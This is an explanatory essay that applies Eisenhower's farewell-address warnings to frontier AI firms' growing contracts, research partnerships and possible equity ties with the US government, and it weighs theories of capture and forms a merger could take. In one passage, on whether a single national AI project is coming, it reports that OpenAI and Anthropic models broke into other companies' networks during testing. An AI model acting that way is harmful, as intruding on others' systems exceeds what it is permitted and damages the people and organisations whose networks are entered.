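# Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex and the scientific-technological elite, applied to AI

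## Eisenhower's two warnings and the theory that grew from them

The military-industrial complex is the alliance of the armed forces and the firms that supply them, two groups with shared interests and political influence. President Dwight D. Eisenhower introduced the phrase to the public on January 17, 1961, in a televised farewell address three days before he left office. In the same address he gave a second warning, that public policy might become captive to a "scientific-technological elite", technical experts whose knowledge of a subject could let them steer what the government does.

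Both warnings now come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. A few American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use these models. The frontier AI firms and national security agencies might form a joint AI effort, ranging from a set of shared contracts to a single merged project. The worry is that the firms and officials in charge would form a coalition, run the effort for their common benefit and escape democratic control. Democratic control means that voters, legislators and courts can learn what a program does, change it and end it.

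### The address

In the transcript on the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address* page, Eisenhower discusses balance before giving his two warnings. He said that in any crisis people are repeatedly tempted to believe that "some spectacular and costly action could become the miraculous solution", and his examples included a huge increase in new weapons and a dramatic expansion of research. He called instead for balancing considerations such as cost against hoped-for advantage, and the action of the moment against the welfare of the future. He then said that new threats constantly arise, and that he would mention two.

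He began the first by saying that the United States had no arms industry until the Second World War, and that makers of plowshares could make swords when the country needed them. The Cold War made it too risky to improvise a defense in an emergency, so the country had built "a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions". Three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. He said the combined economic, political and "even spiritual" influence of the military and the arms industry reached every city, statehouse and federal office. Government therefore had to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

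The words "sought or unsought" mean that the danger can be real without anyone plotting it. Eisenhower explained this in a June 1967 letter to a professor who had asked about the origins of the warning. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Explains the Origins and Meaning of His “Military-Industrial Complex” Warning*, he did not believe that any group in the United States wanted war. He had concluded while working with the War Policies Commission in the early 1930s that American industry did not want war for profit. He worried about an "identity of interest" in peacetime, when the armed forces, the arms makers and political officials could all come to favor ever more weapons. *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the concept of the military-industrial complex, attributes to him the harsher view that arms firms would treat any easing of the Cold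 War as an unacceptable threat to their business. He may have thought so privately, but he did not say it in the address, and it fits poorly with the letter.

Eisenhower also thought the arms industry was necessary. "We recognize the imperative need for this development," he said, immediately before he turned to its "grave implications". *The “Military-Industrial Complex” Myth* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) argues that critics forget this half of the passage, and that Eisenhower considered the complex "vital, not insidious". The first point is fair, but the second goes too far, because Eisenhower held both views. At a press conference shortly after the address, as Salisbury recounts, he spoke of the complex's "insidious penetration of our own minds". This matters for AI because people often answer worries about a joint AI effort by saying that the country needs one, and Eisenhower granted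 the equivalent point about weapons before he gave his warning.

Eisenhower's second warning followed from the first, since he held the "technological revolution" largely responsible for the new military posture. Research had become complex and costly, and the federal government conducted, commissioned or directed a growing share of it. Teams of scientists in laboratories had overshadowed the solitary inventor, and in the universities "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". Eisenhower warned that federal jobs and project money could come to dominate the nation's scholars. He saw an equal danger in the opposite direction, that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He did not name any members of that elite.

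Eisenhower's remedy for the military-industrial complex was "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry". He said only such citizens could make the machinery of defense serve peaceful goals. For the forces in his second warning, he looked to statesmanship. He proposed no law or new agency for either. He did not mention that the second danger, if it came true, would weaken the remedy for the first. Citizens can be knowledgeable only about things they are able to find out, and a technical elite has power because it knows things that other people don't.

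### How the phrase came about

Eisenhower first raised the idea of a farewell speech with his chief speechwriter, the political scientist Malcolm Moos, in May 1959. A few days later he wrote to his brother Milton about possible subjects. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower’s Early Plans for His Farewell Address* lists these as the economy, education, foreign affairs and the responsibilities of citizens and government.

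The arms industry had become a leading theme by October 31, 1960, when Moos met his assistants to plan the president's last State of the Union message. One of them, a naval officer named Ralph Williams, wrote up the conversation. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Memorandum Proposing Themes for President Eisenhower’s 1961 State of the Union Address* describes Williams's concern about senior officers who moved into private defense companies. Schlesinger, in *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex ... Drafting Ike's Farewell*, quotes his sharpest line, that "merchants of death" must not come to dictate national policy. The phrase was a slogan of the 1930s, when, according to The Nation, the idea that arms makers promoted war was a potent political issue. The address Eisenhower gave eleven weeks later did not use the slogan or cast anyone as a villain.

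Historians used to believe, based on Williams's recollection, that the drafters first wrote "war-based" industrial complex and later changed the word to "military". In 2010 Moos's son sent the Eisenhower library 21 previously unknown drafts that he had found in a family boathouse in Minnesota. The archivist who processed them told reporters that "military-industrial complex" had been there from the first draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower’s farewell address* (2010). Schlesinger reports that an early version had "military-industrial-scientific complex" until the president's science adviser objected, and that a later one had "military-industrial-congressional complex" until Eisenhower decided it would be rude to scold Congress. Neither story fits easily with the archivist's account, and the drafts are better evidence than anecdotes. Later writers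 added Congress to the phrase, whether or not Eisenhower had ever removed it.

The phrase "military-industrial complex" had no theory behind it. Hess, the other assistant on the team, quotes Williams in *Eisenhower's farewell addresses* as saying that he did not know how to end a sentence when the word "complex" came to him.

### Theories of the complex

Two theories were already available. In *The Garrison State*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) described a possible future in which "specialists on violence" would displace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He offered it as one of several versions of the future for people to weigh when they act. The soldiers in his forecast learn the skills of civilian management and then rule autocratically. They even out incomes to keep the population united, impose compulsory labor, and hold back production that could have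 gone to consumers. Petersen (2003), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on civil-military relations, stresses that Lasswell thought this future probable but not inevitable. Aaron Friedberg later argued that Americans' distrust of strong government had kept the country from going that way. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Moos had written about the danger of the United States becoming a garrison state before he drafted the address.

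The sociologist C. Wright Mills supplied the other theory five years before Eisenhower spoke. Mills (1956), in *The Power Elite*, argued that the people at the top of the corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch now made the decisions of national consequence together. His evidence was that military and corporate needs coincided in an economy that stayed on a war footing, and that the members of this elite came from similar backgrounds, went to similar schools, sat on the same boards and took on one another's point of view. He placed the professional politicians in Congress, who had lost influence, at "the middle levels of power". The elite was "frequently in some tension", he wrote, and came together only at certain points and in moments of crisis.

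After the address, writers turned their attention to government contracts. Don K. Price argued in *The Scientific Estate* (1965) that federal grants and contracts had blurred the line between public and private power. He was fairly relaxed about this, because scientists still depended on administrators and politicians to turn knowledge into policy. H. L. Nieburg was more worried, and in *In the Name of Science* (1966) he described a "contract state" that had handed so much technical work to private firms that it was losing the skill to judge what it bought. Later writers often use "contractor state" for the same thing, a government that does much of its work through private contractors and so comes to rely on their staff and knowledge. Such contractors can get their way without bribes or threats, because the government cannot easily tell when they are wrong.

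Seymour Melman thought the state was in charge of the military-industrial complex. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), which Salisbury summarizes at length, he argued that Eisenhower's loose collection of interests had become something like a single company during the 1960s. Its head office was the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, which directed the military firms. Melman argued that weapons production deprived civilian industry of engineers and capital. He also noticed that secrecy and technical obscurity protected the arrangement, because only people with clearances or advanced training seemed qualified to criticize it.

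Political scientists use the term iron triangle for a stable exchange of favors among a government agency, the firms it pays and the legislators who fund it. The fullest account of how the triangle works in defense is Gordon Adams's *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981), which studied the political influence of eight large contractors, among them Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop. In his account, corporate interests had come to dominate a small "policy sub-government" that sat apart from ordinary policymaking, and the agency, the firms and the legislators all worked to keep outsiders away from it. Adams wrote that in time they become "unwitting victims of their own isolation", sure that they are serving the public as well as themselves. This explains how the influence Eisenhower warned about can be "unsought", because people who hear only from one another stop meeting anyone who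 would tell them they were mistaken.

The theorists agree that an alliance exists but disagree about who leads it. Lasswell expected soldiers to lead, and Melman thought state managers already did. Nieburg and Gordon Adams saw power moving to the firms. The economist Walter Adams argued in 1968 that the state had created and sustained the complex through its own policies, and so could also end it. Mills had the most flexible answer. He wrote that whichever group seems to lead depends on "the tasks of the period", but added that the elite itself defines those tasks. In the 1950s it had defined them as defense and foreign affairs, so the generals led.

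Salisbury rejects the question, or at least the rigid triangle it assumes. She argues that the triangle leaves out universities, and that each of its three corners contains many actors who often want different things. She also argues that nobody designed the complex, citing its waste and failures as evidence. This seems right as an argument against a master plan, but it is weaker as an argument against influence, because a badly run program can still pay its contractors very well.

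The disagreement affects which protections a joint AI effort would need. If firms would lead it, the useful protections are those that limit firms, such as lobbying rules and experts employed by the government who can check suppliers' claims. If officials would lead it, those protections would not address the main problem, an executive branch with powerful new tools and companies that could not refuse it. A government strong enough to discipline the firms might itself be a danger.

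### From arms makers to AI firms

Writers soon extended Eisenhower's phrase. Senator J. William Fulbright spoke of a "military-industrial-academic complex" later in the 1960s, and critics have since attached "-industrial complex" to healthcare, criminal justice and much else. Applying it to technology companies had a firmer basis, because the defense industry was changing. Until the 1990s, Salisbury writes, military technology tended to be ahead of civilian technology, and inventions passed from the armed forces to the market. By the 2010s, in many fields, they were passing the other way. The Pentagon had to buy technology, including AI, from big civilian firms that did not think of themselves as defense contractors.

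The second warning spread separately, on the political right. In *Eisenhower's Farewell Address at 60*, published in The American Conservative in 2021, Pavlos Papadopoulos applied the phrase "scientific-technological elite" to public health experts, and to the large technology platforms after they acted against a sitting president. The piece is a polemic and has little to do with arms contracts. Still, he found the same weakness in Eisenhower's remedy, arguing that statesmen can't easily supervise an expert class when the statesmen themselves come from the universities that produce it.

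President Joe Biden connected Eisenhower's warning to AI in his farewell address on January 15, 2025 (*‘I Want to Warn the Country’*, 2025). He quoted Eisenhower on misplaced power and said he was equally concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". After discussing misinformation, the decline of the press and social media companies that had given up fact-checking, he turned to AI, which he called the most consequential technology of the time. He said that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy and security. He added that in the age of AI it was more important than ever that the people govern, and then that America, not China, must lead the world in developing the technology.

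That pairing is close to Eisenhower's. Each president endorsed a buildup against a foreign rival and warned about the people who would carry it out. But Biden dropped the word "military" and focused on the concentration of wealth among a very few people, which he called an oligarchy. His proposals included tax reform, limits on hidden campaign money, term limits for the Supreme Court and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. None of them addresses the government becoming a major buyer, partner or owner of advanced AI. Biden feared that rich companies would overpower the government, but in a joint AI effort, companies and parts of the government could be on the same side.

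In a joint AI effort, Eisenhower's two warnings would also apply to the same firms. In 1961 he could treat arms makers and scientists as different groups with different kinds of power, but a frontier AI firm would belong to both. It would sell the government a system and employ many of the people best able to say what the system can do, how dangerous it is and how much more of it the country needs.

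### Four claims

People who fear such a coalition tend to describe it all at once, which makes the fear hard to test. The fear combines four claims.

1. The coalition gains influence over the people who should oversee it. The name for the end state is capture, in which a public body serves the firms that it should be overseeing or buying from on the public's behalf. Evidence would include legislators who back a program for the jobs in their districts, and officials who get the facts they need to judge a firm from the firm itself. This is Gordon Adams's territory, and Nieburg's.

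2. Its members need each other enough to act together. Mills thought that the interests of generals and executives coincided, but he called the coincidence uneasy. An AI firm with plenty of private customers might be able to walk away from the government, and a government with several suppliers, or the ability to build its own models, might be able to walk away from a firm. If either can leave cheaply, the coalition may not survive its first serious quarrel.

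3. It outlasts its original purpose. Eisenhower's arms industry existed to deter the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Cook argued in 1964 that military spending had created "enormous complexes that perpetuate themselves only through the expenditure of more billions". The equivalent claim about AI is that an effort begun to stay ahead of China would continue, and find new reasons to continue, after that race had ended or stopped mattering.

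4. The public loses the means to stop it. Voters, legislators and courts could no longer find out what the effort was doing, or could find out and do nothing about it. Lasswell's garrison state is the extreme case.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. A firm might have great influence over a congressional committee and no loyalty to the agency that buys from it. A program might run for decades past its purpose while Congress keeps the power to end it in any year's budget. The full thesis needs all four claims to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them alone, though one could make another more likely. For example, a coalition that had captured its overseers would find it easier to outlive its purpose. The first three claims together describe a powerful and durable lobby, which is harmful but fairly familiar. The coalition becomes the danger to "our liberties or democratic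 processes" that Eisenhower had in mind only if the fourth also holds.

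## How frontier AI firms and the US government are already joined, and how they might merge

As of late 2026, a coalition of AI firms and officials would be held together mostly by contracts, many of them less than two years old. The Energy Department also runs a large research program with the firms, and the White House has begun to influence when they release their models.

### From cloud computing to classified AI

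Technology companies sold to the military and the intelligence agencies well before they had chatbots. Much of the early money went to cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing power in a company's data centers. From 2018 to 2022, Microsoft won awards worth $13.5 billion, Amazon $10.2 billion, and Google's parent company Alphabet $4.3 billion, according to figures from the nonprofit research group Tech Inquiry cited in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024).

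González also found that the five largest publicly disclosed contracts of 2019 to 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, and it may spend far less. The Tech Inquiry figures are closer to what the agencies actually spent. Both sets of figures leave out secret contracts.

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI firms, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, to develop AI for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, which is little money for companies of this size. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).

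In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

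On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced the agreements for classified networks with eight companies. Some reports say seven because the morning announcement named seven, and the Pentagon's technology office added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The War Department's updated official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names all eight. ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Some of the agreements may not have been signed by that date, since a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say what it would pay.

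The list includes the model builders OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the startup Reflection. It also includes Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which run data centers. The agreements therefore cover most of the supply chain for frontier AI. They apply to networks classified as secret or higher and allow "lawful operational use".

Anthropic is missing because it insisted on contract limits against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the department's first priority was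 now to have several.

It is hard to tell how much the military depends on any of this. The War Department reported in May that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. But an official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents there at all, and that they could do in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. One person's complaint doesn't settle the matter, but counts of users and agents are poor evidence of dependence.

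### What the contract papers contain

The public knows what is in some of these deals because The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of documents. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on these pages, which are heavily redacted and cover the four agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. The Intercept is hostile to the arrangement and is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its commentary deserves some skepticism, but the contract language it quotes is the best evidence available.

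The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ran from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also have a provision on sharing information, which works in both directions:

- The Pentagon may give the companies data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI in future.
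- The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and feedback on the Pentagon's own AI strategy. They also forecast the risks of their own products.

Google's agreement commits it to "inform" the department's strategy on frontier AI and brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Google would also teach seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join military staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation.

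A company that comments on its customer's strategy has a chance to shape what the customer buys. Gordon Adams described something similar in the weapons business, where the agency and its suppliers worked out policy among themselves. But a buyer of new technology has to ask somebody what the technology can do. The published papers show that the companies had an opportunity to influence decisions, though they contain no example of a company's advice changing one.

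An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated February 27, 2026, extended the work to classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers would work inside the military to help government staff install and use the company's systems. OpenAI could send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission. The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text.

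The Intercept found no such oversight section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which could include one.

Two other documents contain a request that OpenAI's model seldom refuse what the military asks of it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such term. If so, the drafts show only what somebody in the negotiations wanted. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

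Outsiders cannot easily check that. On July 6, two months after the eight agreements were announced, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the policy, wrote to the defense secretary that his department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details about them. She asked for the full text of each agreement and whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked how the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

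### The Genesis Mission

The other large link is through the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page since updated, describes the plan as combining the laboratories' computing power, scientific data and AI "into a single integrated system". The mission produced 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

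In this mission, the companies are giving resources to the government. In October 2026, eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's pledge equals the maximum value of its original July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, although credits probably cost a company less than their stated value.

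The companies get a place in the program in return. For one $293 million funding round, the department required large research teams to include a private partner. Wilkinson notes that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards. Eisenhower worried that a government contract would replace a scholar's curiosity, and a scientist who wanted one of these larger awards also needed a company. Who is paying for the program is also disputed. Darío Gil, the official in charge, denied to Zhang that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis.

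Anthropic is one of the eleven donors. In the same autumn, one department was accepting its tools while another was removing the last of them and fighting the company in court. Government agencies are separate customers with different needs and attitudes, so a company could belong to a coalition with one agency while in conflict with another.

### Five forms a merger could take

A joint AI effort could be much looser or tighter than any of this. The table compares five forms, from loosest to tightest, on four questions. The answers are typical, but a real arrangement could mix them.

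| Form | Who owns the models? | Who pays? | Who commands? | Who can see inside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary purchase | The firm | Agencies pay for use, as one customer among many | The firm decides what to build; the agency decides how to use it, within the terms of sale | The agency sees what a large customer sees; Congress can ask for the contract |
| Embedded contracting | The firm | Private investors fund the models; agencies fund military versions | The firm directs development; officers direct use, with the firm's engineers beside them | Firm and agency see a good deal of each other; outsiders see little |
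| Soft nationalization | The firm, perhaps with a government share | Mostly private investors | The firm, subject to government power over releases, customers or training | Officials who test or inspect; the public only where rules require disclosure |
| Joint venture | The firms, or the firms and government together | Congress and private investors | A joint board, with security officials setting the goals | Staff with clearances, and some members of Congress |
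| State-run project | The government | Congress | A government chain of command | Staff with clearances, and probably fewer members of Congress |

GenAI.mil is close to an ordinary purchase. Staff use a government version of a product that the public also uses, and the Pentagon can add or drop a supplier. The 2025 agreements and the OpenAI amendment are embedded contracting, because people and plans move between the government and the firms along with the software.

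"Soft nationalization" is a term from AI governance research for a gradual increase in government control over AI firms that stops short of taking them over. The government could require reports on large training runs, place inspectors inside a laboratory, approve a firm's customers, license its models or appoint someone to its board. Researchers who use the term predict that officials will adopt more of these measures as they grow more worried about national security, each time choosing one that addresses the worry without unacceptable drawbacks. Officials would resort to outright ownership last, if ever. The parent companies are among the most valuable in the world, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business. A seizure would bring years of litigation and end the competition that many officials credit for the American lead in AI.

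This prediction has held up so far. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release, as Rajan and Dey (2026) reported in *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source in the NBC Palm Springs report. Export controls held up Anthropic's newest Claude models until the government lifted the controls after negotiations. The government did not own or pay for the models in any of these cases, but in the last two it affected who could use them.

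Private government requests are also harder to control democratically than rules. A company can sue over a rule, and Congress can rewrite it. If a company complies with a private request, a court may have nothing to review, and the public may never hear about it.

### Public ownership

The government might also take shares in AI firms. It already owns stock in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in exchange for federal money that originally had no such condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It paid $8.9 billion for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Anthropic was not in talks about equity then, Rajan and Dey noted.

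By July, OpenAI was in early talks about a plan in which leading AI companies would each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs. The plan is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. A deal of that size would probably need an act of Congress.

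Other proposals would give the government anything from money alone to outright control. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists government representatives on company boards, targeted taxes, and equity in exchange for federal funding. A board seat may raise no money, but unlike a tax, it gives the government a say in what a company does. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to hold 50% of the companies, which would in effect put them under federal control, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs.

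The opposition comes mostly from people who favor free markets. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

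Public ownership could make the firms harder to restrain, the opposite of what Sanders and Ackerman intend. A government that owns 5% of every leading AI company loses money whenever it delays a model or cancels a large contract. Dividends might also make voters less willing to see the companies held back, though probably not by much, since 5% of OpenAI would come to roughly $125 of stock per American.

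### Is a single project coming?

The best-known forecast of a closer union between AI firms and the government is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work.) He expected startling advances in AI to frighten Washington into acting late and suddenly, as it had in the Covid pandemic. Congress would then spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

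He did not think this required literal nationalization. The relationship "might look like" the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Or the cloud companies, AI labs and government might form a joint venture, into which the labs would merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks. Boeing and Lockheed are private companies that compete for government orders, whereas a merged venture would have no American rival. In either case, he expected the companies to sell civilian products once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

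Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why only the government was suited to be in charge. He argued that a startup cannot protect its models from Chinese spies, and that commercial rivals can't easily slow down together when a safety problem appears. Above all, he thought that AI far beyond human ability would be the most powerful weapon, and that no chief executive should command it. In his view, the government was constrained by courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these checks had lasted for centuries.

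That last argument is the reverse of Eisenhower's worry. Aschenbrenner trusted the existing checks to restrain the project, but the thesis is that such a project would weaken them. He did want Congress involved, partly for that reason.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal, recommending a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted the idea of a national effort but preferred to model it on the Apollo program, which was public, civilian and spread across society. Martell had been the first head of the Pentagon office that later handled the July 2025 agreements. He and Chessen argued that secret, centralized development "would concentrate power in the hands of the few", would feed public suspicion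 of AI and could provoke a militarized race that China might win. By their estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today.

Others doubt that a single project is inevitable. Steel, electricity and computing all matter enormously in war, but governments bought them on the open market rather than gathering those industries' engineers at a secret site. They kept secret only the last steps that turned these inputs into weapons. Nuclear weapons were the exception. On this view, AI is also an input, and a model becomes militarily useful once someone connects it to secret data and special tools, which the armed forces already know how to protect.

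The reply is that frontier AI has a choke point that electricity lacks. Training the best models takes enormous clusters of chips and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, that a spy could copy. If stealing that file gives an enemy most of the benefit, guarding only the last step is not enough, and the government will want control much earlier in the process. So the disagreement is largely about how much of a model's military value is in its weights.

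The record up to late 2026 favors the doubters, though not decisively. The Pentagon treated the model inside Maven, its targeting and intelligence system from the software company Palantir, as an input and replaced it within months. Aschenbrenner had also suggested that AI hacking critical systems on its own might be the shock that moved Washington to act. Something like that has now happened without leading to a merger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, as The Intercept notes. Pentagon policy also works against a merger, because a merged national lab would be the kind of single supplier that Michael called a mistake.

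His forecast runs to the end of 2028, however, and he expected officials to do little before suddenly doing a great deal. The forecast is also vague. It has already partly come true if "some form" of project includes defense contracts like Lockheed's, but there is no public sign of a project that gathers a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

The commission's proposal has fared worse. Genesis is the closest thing to it, and resembles the Apollo alternative more than a Manhattan Project because companies and universities take part openly and the stated aim is better science. The sums announced are also far smaller. The companies' $2.4 billion in pledges and the $293 million funding round total less than 3% of what Chessen and Martell thought either historical program would cost per year today.

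### Which forms fit the thesis

The joint venture fits the thesis best. Its private owners would still seek a profit, and its officials would have a program and a budget to defend. Both would know secrets that their critics did not. Congress would spend enough on it to matter to many districts, and the government would have nowhere else to buy because the leading labs would be inside the venture. All four of the thesis's claims could be true of such a body, but none would necessarily be.

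Eisenhower's warning is a poor fit for ordinary purchases, because either side can leave. It also fits awkwardly with a fully state-run project. If the researchers became government employees and the government owned the models, AI firms would no longer be partners with interests of their own. Contractors would still supply chips and buildings, much as contractors supplied the Manhattan Project, but the executive branch would hold most of the power. That danger is closer to Lasswell's garrison state, or to Melman's Pentagon with its subordinate firms, than to an alliance between business and government.

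Today's embedded contracts have several features of the coalition on a small scale, including shared plans, company engineers in military headquarters and terms that a senator could not see. But the AI firms earn most of their income elsewhere, so they have less reason than Lockheed to fight for a Pentagon program. The agencies also have several suppliers, which gives them less reason to protect any one of them.

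Soft nationalization could make capture harder or easier, depending on which controls the government uses. Inspectors who report to Congress and can stop a release would make it harder. Government shares in the companies, or informal deals over which customers get a model first, would give officials and executives more interests in common and fewer reasons to explain themselves.

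## How jobs, contracts and lobbying win support in Congress

A joint AI effort would need money or permission from Congress, so the people running it would want allies there. Weapons makers have won allies by employing voters in members' districts, hiring lobbyists and former officials, and helping pay for campaigns.

### Why early studies found so little

In the 1970s, Robert Leggett, a California Democrat, was among the members of the House Armed Services Committee most eager to cut military spending, but he still lobbied for the naval shipyard and the air base in his area. With 8,000 people in his district working on a submarine, he said, "I've got to be picky and choosy about what I try to terminate."

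Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, asked whether members' loyalty to defense programs in their districts extends to military programs built elsewhere. Nobody doubted that a member would protect a program that employed 8,000 constituents. The stronger claim is that having those jobs in the district also makes the member a hawk on military programs in general. Eisenhower's worry about public policy as a whole depends on that claim, or at least on members trading votes for one another's programs.

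The studies that Ray reviewed found little evidence that defense spending in a state or district changes how its members of Congress vote. Senators from states with a lot of defense work were slightly more hawkish, but the correlations were small, and party and ideology may have mattered more. Studies of the House also gave the idea little support. These findings were a problem for the theory of the iron triangle, which assumes that defense money in members' districts helps win their votes.

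### Dependence matters more than dollars

In *The American Warfare State* (2014), the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe looked at how much local economies depended on defense money. She thought earlier studies had measured the wrong thing because they assumed the money was equally important wherever it arrived.

Suppose a missile plant employs 2,000 people in a county with 20,000 jobs. That is one worker in ten, and many of the others sell things to the plant's workers or teach their children. In a county with a million jobs, the same plant would employ one worker in 500, and most residents would learn of its closing from the news. The plant's share of local jobs is 50 times as large in the small county, but a study that counts jobs or dollars would treat the two cases as identical.

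That can hide a real effect. Suppose ten House members each have such a plant. Two of them represent small economies, and the plant makes them 20 percentage points more likely to support a military program. The other eight represent large economies and ignore it. Across all ten, the average effect is only 4 points, which a researcher could easily miss among everything else that moves a vote. (Real districts blur this further. They average about 760,000 people, so one plant rarely makes a whole district dependent. Several towns would each need a plant or a base.)

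Older studies also had poor data. In *Perpetuating the US Military Economy*, the book's introduction, Thorpe explains that researchers could count bases and naval yards but had no ready list of the private sites where companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon worked. They also lacked reliable records of subcontracts, through which most of the money eventually passes. Thorpe compiled such a list and traced contracts down to the second level of distribution.

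To measure dependence, Thorpe multiplied the number of defense facilities in a district by a score for how sparsely populated it was, a proxy for an economy with few other industries. The data covered all 435 House districts in three Congresses, from 1993 to 1998. Districts had two facilities on average and 16 at most. Thorpe scored members from 0 to 1 on their support for the military in more than 30 recorded votes, on issues such as the B-2 bomber, missile defense and across-the-board cuts.

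The most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from the dependent districts, as Thorpe told UW Today, the University of Washington's news site. The stories and the earlier statistics could therefore both be right, because local defense work matters a great deal to some members but very little to most.

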